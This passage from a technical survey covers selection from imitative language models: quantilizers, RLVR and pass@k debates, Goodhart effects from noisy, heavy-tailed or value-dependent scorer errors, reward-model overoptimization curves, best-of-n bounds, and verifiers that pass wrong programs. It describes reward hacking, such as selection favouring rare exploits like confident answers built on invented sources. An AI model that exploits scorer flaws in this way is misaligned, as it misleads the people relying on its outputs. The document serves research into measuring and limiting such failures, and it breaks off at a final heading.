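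Whether the k/q limit covers such harm depends on how the letters' effects combine. If each letter does separate damage, the total over m letters is at most m · k/q. If the damage comes from their combination, the limit weakens to k/q^m, because density ratios multiply over a sequence. For example, one large stock sale may be harmless on any given day, but a long run of them might crash the market. MIRI's announcement mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

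One solution is to rank whole sequences of actions and select only once, which keeps the density ratio of the sequence at 1/q. Carey's theory does this by treating an entire policy as a single choice. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) extends quantilizers to settings where each action affects the situations that follow. It replaces the single hidden cost with an unknown penalty in the reward. It builds on an earlier result for repeated games that assumes independent costs. That assumption would not hold in the trading example, where the harm of one sale depends on the others.

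### Whether training can go beyond the base model

In 2025 and 2026, researchers debated how far a model can move beyond its base distribution when training favors its successful outputs. The debate concerned reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which is widely used for mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem several times, a verifier checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If this only shifts probability among solutions the base model would sometimes have found anyway, the trained model stays within the base model's range.

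Researchers usually measure that range with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, it has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the one-attempt success rate rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while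 the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read a base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems. The base model also predicted the trained model's solutions about as well as its own more typical ones, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k they tested.

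*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, a 2026 reply, challenges the conclusion by following individual problems instead of the total. It found that during training the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but stopped solving others that the base model could solve. The losses increasingly offset the gains, so a fall in pass@256 doesn't show that the model learned nothing new. The reply overstates the gains when it describes them as problems that the base model could not solve at all, because a model with a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem would still fail all 256 attempts 77 percent of the time.

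Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain that the usual method works poorly on the hardest problems because it compares each attempt with the average of its group. If every attempt fails, there is no difference to learn from. They added a small number of solutions written by a teacher model for problems at the edge of the model's ability, then continued with reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Because the added solutions came from a teacher, the gain doesn't show that a model can get this far by selecting among its own outputs.

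*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that partly reconciles the two sides. The chance of completing a long solution falls exponentially with the number of steps, so a model that gets better at steps it can already do may start to solve problems it almost never solved before. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. Raising each step's success rate to 90 percent, which is less than double, raises the overall success rate to 35 percent, about 360 times what it was.

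The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the effect of training depends on how close the task is to what the base model can do. Training mostly improves performance on tasks the model already manages, and may produce new behavior at the edge of its competence. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) adds that training can also make a model lose solutions that were rare in the base model, on the problems where repeated sampling is most useful. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changed the distribution of outputs but not the models' internal representations of arithmetic errors.

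For the safety of selection, how likely a solution was under the base model matters more than whether the model could produce it at all. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even randomly chosen words would produce a correct solution. A language model normally gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text, so knowing that the imitator could have written something rules out almost nothing. The ten-step calculation also applies to a harmful plan whose steps all look ordinary, if a scorer rewards each step.

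## How errors in the scorer turn selection into Goodhart effects

A selection step is equally strong with a good or bad scorer, but its effect on true value depends on the scorer's quality. Selection does harm when scoring errors put poor answers at the very top of the ranking, even if that happens only once in thousands of answers.

### Random noise and the optimizer's curse

In the simplest model, an answer's proxy score S is its true value V plus an error X. Suppose V and X are independent and both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Let r = Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)), the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in value. The quantity V − r·S then has zero covariance with the score, because Cov(V, S) and r·Var(S) both equal Var(V). For variables that are jointly normal, zero covariance means independence, so choosing an answer by its score leaves the average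 of V − r·S unchanged. If selection raises the average score by some amount, it must therefore raise the average true value by r times that amount:

gain in true value = gain in score × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

The derivation assumes only that selection depends on the score, so the formula holds for both filters and best-of-n sampling. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives the same result and shows that it also holds approximately for noise of any shape within a small range.

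The table shows the case where V and X each have mean 0 and variance 1, so scores have a standard deviation of 1.41. The best of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score therefore averages 2.50, and on average half of that is true value and half is scorer error.

| n | Average score | Average true value | True value with a perfect scorer |
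|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The shortfall, which is regressional Goodhart, appears as soon as there are two answers to choose from and grows with n. But with noise of this kind, true value also grows with n, because r is positive however noisy the scorer is. Even if the noise has nine times the variance of the true value, a tenth of the gain in score is a gain in true value. The noise does waste samples. Best-of-1,000 sampling with the scorer in the table gives about the same true value as best-of-56 sampling with a perfect one.

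Decision analysts call this shortfall the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They showed that people who always choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces their example of several equally good options. With three options, the winning estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and with ten, by 1.54.

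Ben-Haim also gives a short proof of the general result. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its value is no higher than the best option's. The difference between estimate and value is therefore at least as large for the chosen option as for the best one. For the best option that difference averages zero, so the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its value.

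The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options differ in true value. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the average disappointment is 0.54, and the best option is selected 73 percent of the time. The original paper reported an average disappointment of 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced to an error in their simulation.

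Goodhart effects are also weaker when the scorer makes the same error on all the answers being compared. If a scorer overrates every answer about medicine by one point, best-of-n sampling still picks the same answer to a medical question as it would without the error. But a filter that ranks answers to many different questions together would keep too many medical ones.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction that pulls each estimate toward the value expected beforehand. In the normal model, this means multiplying the score's distance from the mean by r. The correction removes the disappointment because a developer using best-of-16 sampling would expect a value of 1.25 instead of 2.50. But it doesn't change which answer is selected if the scorer is equally noisy on all of them.

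### A rare exploit

Suppose instead that the scorer has no noise. True value follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scorer measures it exactly except for one sample in 10,000, which is an exploit that scores +10 but is worth −5. The exploit might be a confident answer based on an invented source.

An ordinary answer practically never scores 10, so an exploit wins whenever it is among the n draws. The chance that it is not among them is 0.9999ⁿ, and in that case the winner is the best of n ordinary answers. If m(n) is the average value of that winner, the average true value after selection is

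0.9999ⁿ · m(n) − 5 · (1 − 0.9999ⁿ).

| n | Chance of drawing an exploit | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.58 | 2.43 |
| 400 | 4% | 3.24 | 2.66 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.88 | 2.46 |
| 3,000 | 26% | 5.22 | 1.33 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 7.74 | −1.74 |

True value peaks at about 2.65 when n is between 300 and 500, and falls below the imitator's average at around n = 5,500, while the score keeps rising. This overoptimization begins long before a typical batch of samples contains an exploit. At n = 400, a batch contains 0.04 exploits on average.

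Expected value peaks early because additional samples soon add very little. At n = 400, one more sample raises the value of the best ordinary answer by about 0.0008. It also has a one in 10,000 chance of being an exploit, which would replace an answer worth about 3 with one worth −5, an expected loss of 0.0008. Beyond that point, each additional sample lowers the expected value. If the exploit were worth −50, the gain and the expected loss would be equal at around n = 70.

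The usual measures of a scorer's quality would not reveal this problem. Across the imitator's samples, this scorer's correlation with true value is 0.99. The noisy scorer from the earlier table has a correlation of only 0.71, yet selecting with it is safe at any n.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain why correlation is such a poor guide. Let Q(u) be the average true value of base samples at score percentile u, with u running from 0 to 1. Since the density ratio of best-of-n sampling at percentile u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, the average true value after selection is

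∫ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, taken from 0 to 1.

At n = 64, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1 percent of scores, while a correlation is computed over the whole range. The curve of true value against n provably has no more turning points than Q. If Q rises throughout, as it does with normal noise, drawing more samples never lowers true value. In the exploit example, Q drops to −5 in the top ten-thousandth of scores, so true value eventually falls as n grows.

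They also proved that a defect in the top fraction δ of scores can change the average true value by at most n·δ times the range of possible values. A test at small n will therefore miss a rare defect. At n = 10, for example, the exploit lowers the average true value by less than 0.01, too little for any realistic test to detect.

### Heavy-tailed errors

An exploit is a very large error that affects only bad answers. Even errors that affect good and bad answers alike can undo the benefit of selection if very large ones are common enough. This depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size increases. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability eventually falls more slowly than any exponential.

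If the scorer's errors have a heavy tail, an error that is already large may easily be even larger. For example, when the probability of exceeding x is proportional to 1/x³, 51 percent of the values above 4 are also above 5, and 97 percent of those above 100 are also above 101. With a bell curve, fewer than 1 percent of the values above 4 standard deviations are also above 5.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about keeping only outputs that score above a threshold, as the threshold rises without limit. Both assume that the score is true value plus an independent error and that true value has a finite average.

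In the first theorem, the error is heavy-tailed and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. The average true value of the surviving outputs then returns to that of the base distribution, so they are on average no better than random samples despite their enormous scores. In the second theorem, the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, as with normal noise, and true value has no upper limit. The average true value of the survivors then grows without limit.

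*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post that grew into the paper, explains the difference by the most likely way for an output to reach a very high score. Suppose true value and error follow the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, and the score is 10. A value of 5 with an error of 5 is then about 70 billion times more likely than a value of 0 with an error of 10. High scores therefore come from both value and error, and stronger selection raises both. With heavy tails, one extreme number is more likely than two moderately large ones, so a very high score comes almost entirely from one source, which is the error if the error has the heavier tail.

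Errors with exponential tails fall between the cases covered by the two theorems. Gui, Shao and colleagues show that with such errors, true value plateaus under selection if it has an upper limit. Suppose half of an imitator's answers are right, right answers are worth 1 and wrong ones 0, and the chance of a large scoring error falls by a factor of e for each point added to its size. Selection then raises accuracy to 73 percent, where it stays however many more samples are drawn.

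Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n sampling with n up to 65,536. With normal errors, true value rose throughout. In five of six combinations with moderately heavy-tailed errors, true value peaked at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 and then declined. With an extremely heavy-tailed error, selection hardly helped at any n. A test can also miss the decline if it doesn't use a large enough n. In simulations by Gui, Shao and colleagues with only slightly heavy-tailed errors, true value was still improving steadily at n = 512, the largest value they tried, although the theory predicts an eventual return to the base average.

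Kwa and colleagues call the return to the starting level "catastrophic Goodhart". A commenter on the blog post objected that ending up where one began is not a catastrophe. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses a skill completely, and that true value cannot fall below its starting level if the errors are independent. This holds because a better answer needs a smaller error in its favor to reach any given score, so filtering by score never favors worse answers over better ones. For an imitator with an acceptable base distribution, independent errors can therefore make selection useless, but they cannot make the average output worse than unselected samples.

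El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) likewise proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful.

Heavy tails also create a problem for methods that limit only KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that if scores are heavy-tailed, some models have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the base model close to zero. Such a model behaves normally almost all the time but occasionally produces an output with an extremely high score. Best-of-n sampling cannot do this, because it makes no output more than n times as likely as it was under the base model. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad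 class of heavy tails, the average score under best-of-n sampling grows no faster than a power of ln n. This bound limits score inflation but doesn't prevent true value from returning to its starting level.

### Tests of two reward models

To see whether real scorers have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, or word pieces, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat.

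They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, a standard test for heavy tails. It measures how far the top K scores lie above the next one on a logarithmic scale. If the tail is heavy in the way the test assumes, the estimate settles at a steady value as K changes. A small K reduces bias by using only the extreme end of the tail, but it leaves few data points, so the estimate is noisy (*Best-of-Tails*, 2026).

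The small model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores for texts from Llama. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. The Llama texts are the more relevant test, because an imitator's samples are much more like them than like random tokens.

Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched automatically for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, but Llama's probability of generating it is about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A model that produced it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama, and its average score would be less than 0.03 higher. Ordinary selection raises the average score far more at the same KL divergence.

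These results suggest light tails but do not rule out rare exploits. If one in 100,000 of Llama's texts were an exploit, a sample of 16,000 would contain one only about 15 percent of the time. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the search did not cover all possible sequences. They also measured the tail of the score, whereas their theorems concern the tail of the error.

That last difference matters for best-of-n sampling, because a developer could remove any heavy tail by squeezing the scores between 0 and 1 without changing which answer is selected. Gui, Shao and colleagues compared several warning signs for 13 reward models on five sets of problems. The spread of the top scores was worse than chance at predicting where limiting n would help. The average correctness of the top-scoring answers predicted this almost perfectly, but so did the scorer's ordinary accuracy at ranking right answers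 above wrong ones. A limit clearly helped in only nine of 130 tests, so the comparison between the two successful signs rests on few cases.

### When errors depend on true value

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that true value rises and then falls, and independent normal noise can't be the only cause of this pattern. If the errors in reward models are light-tailed, as tests by Kwa and colleagues suggest, other independent errors can't explain the fall either. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true value, though they also mention that the errors in OpenAI's reward models might have heavier tails than those in the models they tested.

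Independence is also implausible because of extremal Goodhart, as a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* argues. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of artificial faces. Likewise, the scorer that favors length makes its largest errors on heavily padded answers, which are worse than average. In the exploit example, the scorer makes an error of +15 only on answers worth −5. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* accepts that such extremal failures matter more overall, but assumes independent errors to show that selection can fail even without them.

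Dependence between error and value is not always harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that when errors and true values are jointly normal but correlated, average true value can still grow without limit, even though the correlation between score and value among the selected outputs shrinks toward zero. In this model, the gain in true value is the gain in score times the constant Cov(V, S)/Var(S), so selection either raises true value at every strength or lowers it from the start. True value can rise and then fall only if the relationship between score and value changes toward the top of the scores.

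Kwa and colleagues give an example in which making a scorer more accurate causes such a change. True value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The scorer is exact for answers more than 1 point from the average and adds unbiased normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the rest. A score of 6 or more is then about a million times more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a lucky error than from an answer worth that much. If the same noise affected every answer, the selected answer's true value would grow without limit as selection got stronger. Here it can't, because the best answers get no lucky errors. Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but it should be 1, the top of the noisy range, because answers near the top of that range need less luck to reach a high score.

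Noise in the scorer does more damage when it is larger on bad answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n sampling as a competition between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If scores are normally distributed within each group, the highest of n scores is roughly the group's mean plus its standard deviation times √(2 ln n). The standard deviation therefore matters more as n grows, so if wrong answers have a lower mean but a larger standard deviation, the top-scoring answer will eventually be a wrong one.

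Suppose a scorer gives right answers an average score of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. It ranks a right answer above a wrong one 87 percent of the time, and picking the highest-scoring of a few samples improves accuracy. But the highest scores among right and wrong answers become equal when √(2 ln n) reaches 4, which happens when n is about 3,000. Beyond that, the top-scoring answer is increasingly likely to be wrong, and accuracy eventually approaches zero, however often the imitator is right without selection. Gui, Shao and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with normal noise that grew as true value fell. In one case where selection failed, the scorer still ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly.

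Yano and colleagues tested six reward models on three sets of answers to mathematics problems. Right answers had the higher average score in all 18 combinations, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. This is good evidence that the scorer's errors are not independent of answer quality, since their size appears to vary with it. It is weaker evidence that wrong answers get the highest scores, because unusually low scores raise the variance as much as unusually high ones do. On grade-school problems, the wrong answers' scores were skewed toward the low end for all six reward models. When Gui, Shao and colleagues examined the top eighth of scores, they found answers worse than the imitator's average in only six of 65 combinations of reward model and task, all in programming.

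## How many samples it takes before true quality falls

As n grows, the true quality of the selected answers can keep rising, level off, or peak and then fall, depending on how the scorer errs. To find the peak by experiment, researchers need to know the true quality of answers selected from thousands of samples, on enough prompts to detect small differences. Human ratings are too expensive for that, so researchers use a substitute they can apply to any number of answers, such as a larger reward model or an answer key.

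### A reward model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* was the first careful measurement of this kind. The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its score, the gold score, as true quality. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those comparisons. The smaller models gave the proxy score. The answers came from GPT-3 models that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations, so selection was applied to models trained by imitation.

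The paper lists the winning answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a proxy of 12 million parameters:

| n | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

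For this prompt, the gold score rises, falls and rises again, and a clean curve appears only in the average over many prompts. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, the riddle's usual answer, so the gold score is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment. The experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model. The researchers say its main limitation is that it leaves out any gap between the gold model and what people want.

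### The curve and its peak

On average, the gold score first rose with n and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence and R the gain in gold score over the unselected imitator. The curve that fitted best-of-n sampling was

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the scorer. The researchers chose this formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well.

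The derivative of R is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The gain is back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. At half the distance to the peak, the gain is already three quarters of its maximum. Since n grows exponentially with KL divergence, these points lie very far apart when expressed in samples:

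| Peak at n | KL at the peak (nats) | n for three quarters of the peak gain | n at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 3 | 4,200 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 5 | 890,000 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 11 | 50 billion |

On this curve, moderately overshooting the peak loses little of the gain. If the peak is at n = 64 and a developer uses n = 1,000, the answers keep 87 percent of the peak gain. A rare but severe exploit can cause a much steeper fall, and an average over prompts may hide it until n is large.

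The researchers interpret α and β as two kinds of Goodhart effect. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, as expected if scores are normally distributed, because the best of n scores then lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean and d is close to √(ln n − 1). In the normal-noise model, true value also rises in proportion to d, but less steeply, so the difference between the proxy score's slope and α measures regressional Goodhart. Such noise cannot make true value fall, so the researchers attribute β mainly to extremal Goodhart.

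This interpretation is plausible, but the fit does not test it, because any error that gets worse toward the highest scores would bend the curve downward. The researchers also failed to find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, whose slope they need to interpret α.

### What changes the peak

Larger scorers reached higher gold scores, and β fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. More training data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than adding new data. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. There was weak evidence that scorers with the same test loss withstand selection equally well, whatever their size.

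Gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for imitators with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, although the larger model wrote better answers and gained less from selection. The gap between proxy and gold score was also nearly the same for both. With only two sizes compared, this is weak evidence that the safe value of n depends more on the scorer than on the imitator.

### The comparison with reinforcement learning

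For reinforcement learning, the best fit was R = d(α − β ln d). This curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The curve for best-of-n sampling falls faster, returning to zero at four times the KL divergence at its peak. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Reinforcement learning needs more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, partly because each training step starts from the model that the previous step produced, so the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true value began to fall. Best-of-n sampling reaches 10 nats at an n of about 60,000, but it starts to overoptimize at a lower KL divergence than reinforcement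 learning, so OpenAI's result doesn't show that this n is safe.

The methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. Reinforcement learning at first needs a higher proxy score than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, but it eventually peaks at a higher gold score.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that adding the usual KL divergence penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, so the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

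They also used their formula to predict the effect of training a new scorer between rounds of reinforcement learning. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k and the constants stay the same, the total gain is d(α − β ln d + β ln k). New scorers would then reduce the loss from β but not the regressional shortfall in α. They did not test this prediction.

### A bound from the scorer's average error

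The fitted curve describes one family of scorers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a bound that holds for any scorer with a known mean squared error ε² on the imitator's own samples. They compare best-of-n sampling with a better way of answering, such as always giving a correct answer. Let C be the average density ratio of that better way relative to the imitator, and let true value lie between 0 and R. Once n is large enough, best-of-n sampling falls short of the better way by at most a constant times

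R · C · ln(R/ε)/n + √(n · ε²).

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term follows because the density ratio is at most n, so the mean squared error over the selected answers is at most n · ε² and the average error is at most √n · ε.

The best n balances the two terms and grows roughly as ε^(−2/3), which leaves a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-n sampling cannot guarantee a better rate than this, and that no method can guarantee better than a shortfall proportional to ε. They also designed a cautious sampling rule that achieves the better rate. Reducing the scorer's error to one eighth would cut the guaranteed shortfall to a quarter with best-of-n sampling and to an eighth with their rule.

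Best-of-n sampling does nearly as well as possible when the better way of answering has a modest maximum density ratio. The first term then falls exponentially with n. This is often the case in tasks with right and wrong answers. If the imitator is right a quarter of the time, always being right requires a density ratio of only 4. With the constant set to 1, the bound becomes e^(−n/4) + ε√n:

| Typical scorer error (ε) | Best n | Shortfall at the best n | n at which the bound becomes useless |
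|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 15 | 0.22 | 400 |
| 0.01 | about 22 | 0.05 | 10,000 |

A scorer that is five times as accurate hardly changes the best n, but the result is much better and choosing too large an n does much less harm. When true value measures only whether an answer is right or wrong, its average is a special case of the win rate. Sriraman and Block found best-of-n sampling close to optimal by that measure.

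The second term is a worst case, which arises when the scorer's errors all favor bad answers that selection can reach. Huang and colleagues showed that such cases exist, and their experiments show how much real scorers differ. They drew 20,000 answers to each question in several tests, including GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) and MATH (harder ones). With a small reward model called OASST, accuracy on GSM8K rose with n and then fell for several imitators, while the proxy score kept rising. The next table gives the relative change in accuracy for one imitator, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, at n = 8,192.

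| Scorer | Parameters | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +41.7% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +21.7% |

On GSM8K, only the weakest scorer selected answers that were worse than the imitator's unselected ones. The other scorers may have peaked before 8,192 samples, but the answers they selected at that point were still better than unselected ones. Size alone doesn't explain the ranking, because the scorer with 3 billion parameters did best on MATH.

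### How much selection the training data supports

Developers can usually improve a scorer by collecting more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived how the number of comparisons M and the KL divergence K together limit the gain in true value. The limit grows as

√min(ln M, K).

In their model, the true values of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. A change of K nats can raise the average value by at most σ√(2K), even with perfect knowledge of every value. The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and nothing is known about the rest. On average, the best of those 2pM answers is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) better than a typical one.

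A simple strategy comes within a factor of √2 of this upper limit when M and K are large. It uses the M comparisons to compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which gives a complete ranking of them, and then chooses the best relevant answer.

A developer should therefore let K grow with ln M. A smaller K leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and the comparisons don't contain enough information to support a larger one. For best-of-n sampling, K is about ln n − 1, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies at most doubling n, which adds about 0.7 nats to K. The benefit of more data is small, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √ln M by only 40 percent.

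Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and scorers of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each scorer on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-n sampling to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest average gold score at any n. With the smallest scorer, √ln M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80 percent for √M and 57 percent for M.

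For the smallest scorer, ln M alone explained 99.0 percent of the variation, so its results don't show whether the square root belongs in the formula. For the two larger scorers, the formula with the square root fit better when the labels were free of noise. When simulated inconsistent raters reversed about a third of the labels, that formula still explained about 95 percent of the variation but no longer had a clear advantage over ln M. The experiments give strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly and weaker evidence for the exact formula.

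They also support the advice about K only indirectly. Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak, not the n at which it occurred, and if the gold score was still rising at n = 8,192, the recorded peak is just the score at the end of the range. The theory doesn't predict a fall either. Its ideal scorer gives each answer the average true value that the data imply, so extra selection is useless but never harmful. Trained scorers make confident mistakes about unfamiliar answers, which the theory doesn't account for.

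### Verifiers that pass wrong answers

A program with a verifier can keep sampling until an answer passes. Suppose 20 percent of an imitator's solutions to a programming task are right, and another 5 percent are wrong but pass the tests. Then 80 percent of accepted solutions are right. More attempts make it more likely that some solution passes, but they don't make an accepted solution more likely to be right.

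*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. It used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to judge correctness. Weaker models solved fewer tasks, and a larger share of their programs that passed the verifier were wrong. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, even with unlimited attempts.

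The wrong programs had ordinary bugs. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers. The wrong programs also tended to be less readable than correct ones.

Across a set of tasks, the share of accepted programs that are right falls as the number of attempts grows, even though the chance that an accepted program is right stays the same for each task. Easy tasks produce a passing program early, so later passes come mostly from hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 50 percent of attempts right and 1 percent wrong but passing. The other half are hard, with 1 percent right and 4 percent wrong but passing. After one attempt per task, 91 percent of the accepted programs are right. With unlimited attempts, every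 task gets an accepted program, but only 59 percent of them are right.

Whether the extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a hidden bug does. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit in this example is five attempts per task. If it does four times as much harm, the best limit is two. Stroebl and colleagues found similarly low limits for the four Llama and Code Llama models they examined. With the same fourfold harm, the best limit was at most five attempts for every model, even when computation was free. When errors did less harm, some of the models could use many more attempts.

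The models in this study are old, and stronger ones produce fewer false passes on such simple tasks. But the ceiling applies to any verifier that sometimes passes wrong answers, including a language model used as a judge. A proof checker has no such ceiling because it accepts only valid proofs.

### Averages that hide a fall

More recent reward models can withstand heavy selection on average and still fail on particular problems. Yano and colleagues used 2,878 problem-imitator pairs, mostly in mathematics and programming, with 10,000 answers for each pair. They report accuracy for all pairs and separately for the pairs where selection backfired. The table shows results for four of their reward models.

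| Reward model | All, n = 32 | All, n = 8,192 | Backfiring cases, n = 32 | Backfiring cases, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Ai2's Llama-based model, 8 billion | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Overall accuracy was still rising at n = 8,192 for all four. Accuracy on the backfiring cases falls partly because the researchers picked cases where it did. The last part of the fall is also weak evidence about larger pools. When n is 8,192 and the pool has 10,000 answers, the winner is usually the highest-scoring answer in the pool, so a case fails if that one answer is wrong.

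With the smallest Skywork model, accuracy on the backfiring cases changed little up to n = 512 and was still 13 percent at 2,048. A developer who tested only up to a few hundred samples would have seen almost no sign of the fall in accuracy, and would have missed it even at 8,192 by looking only at the overall average.

### Choosing n in advance

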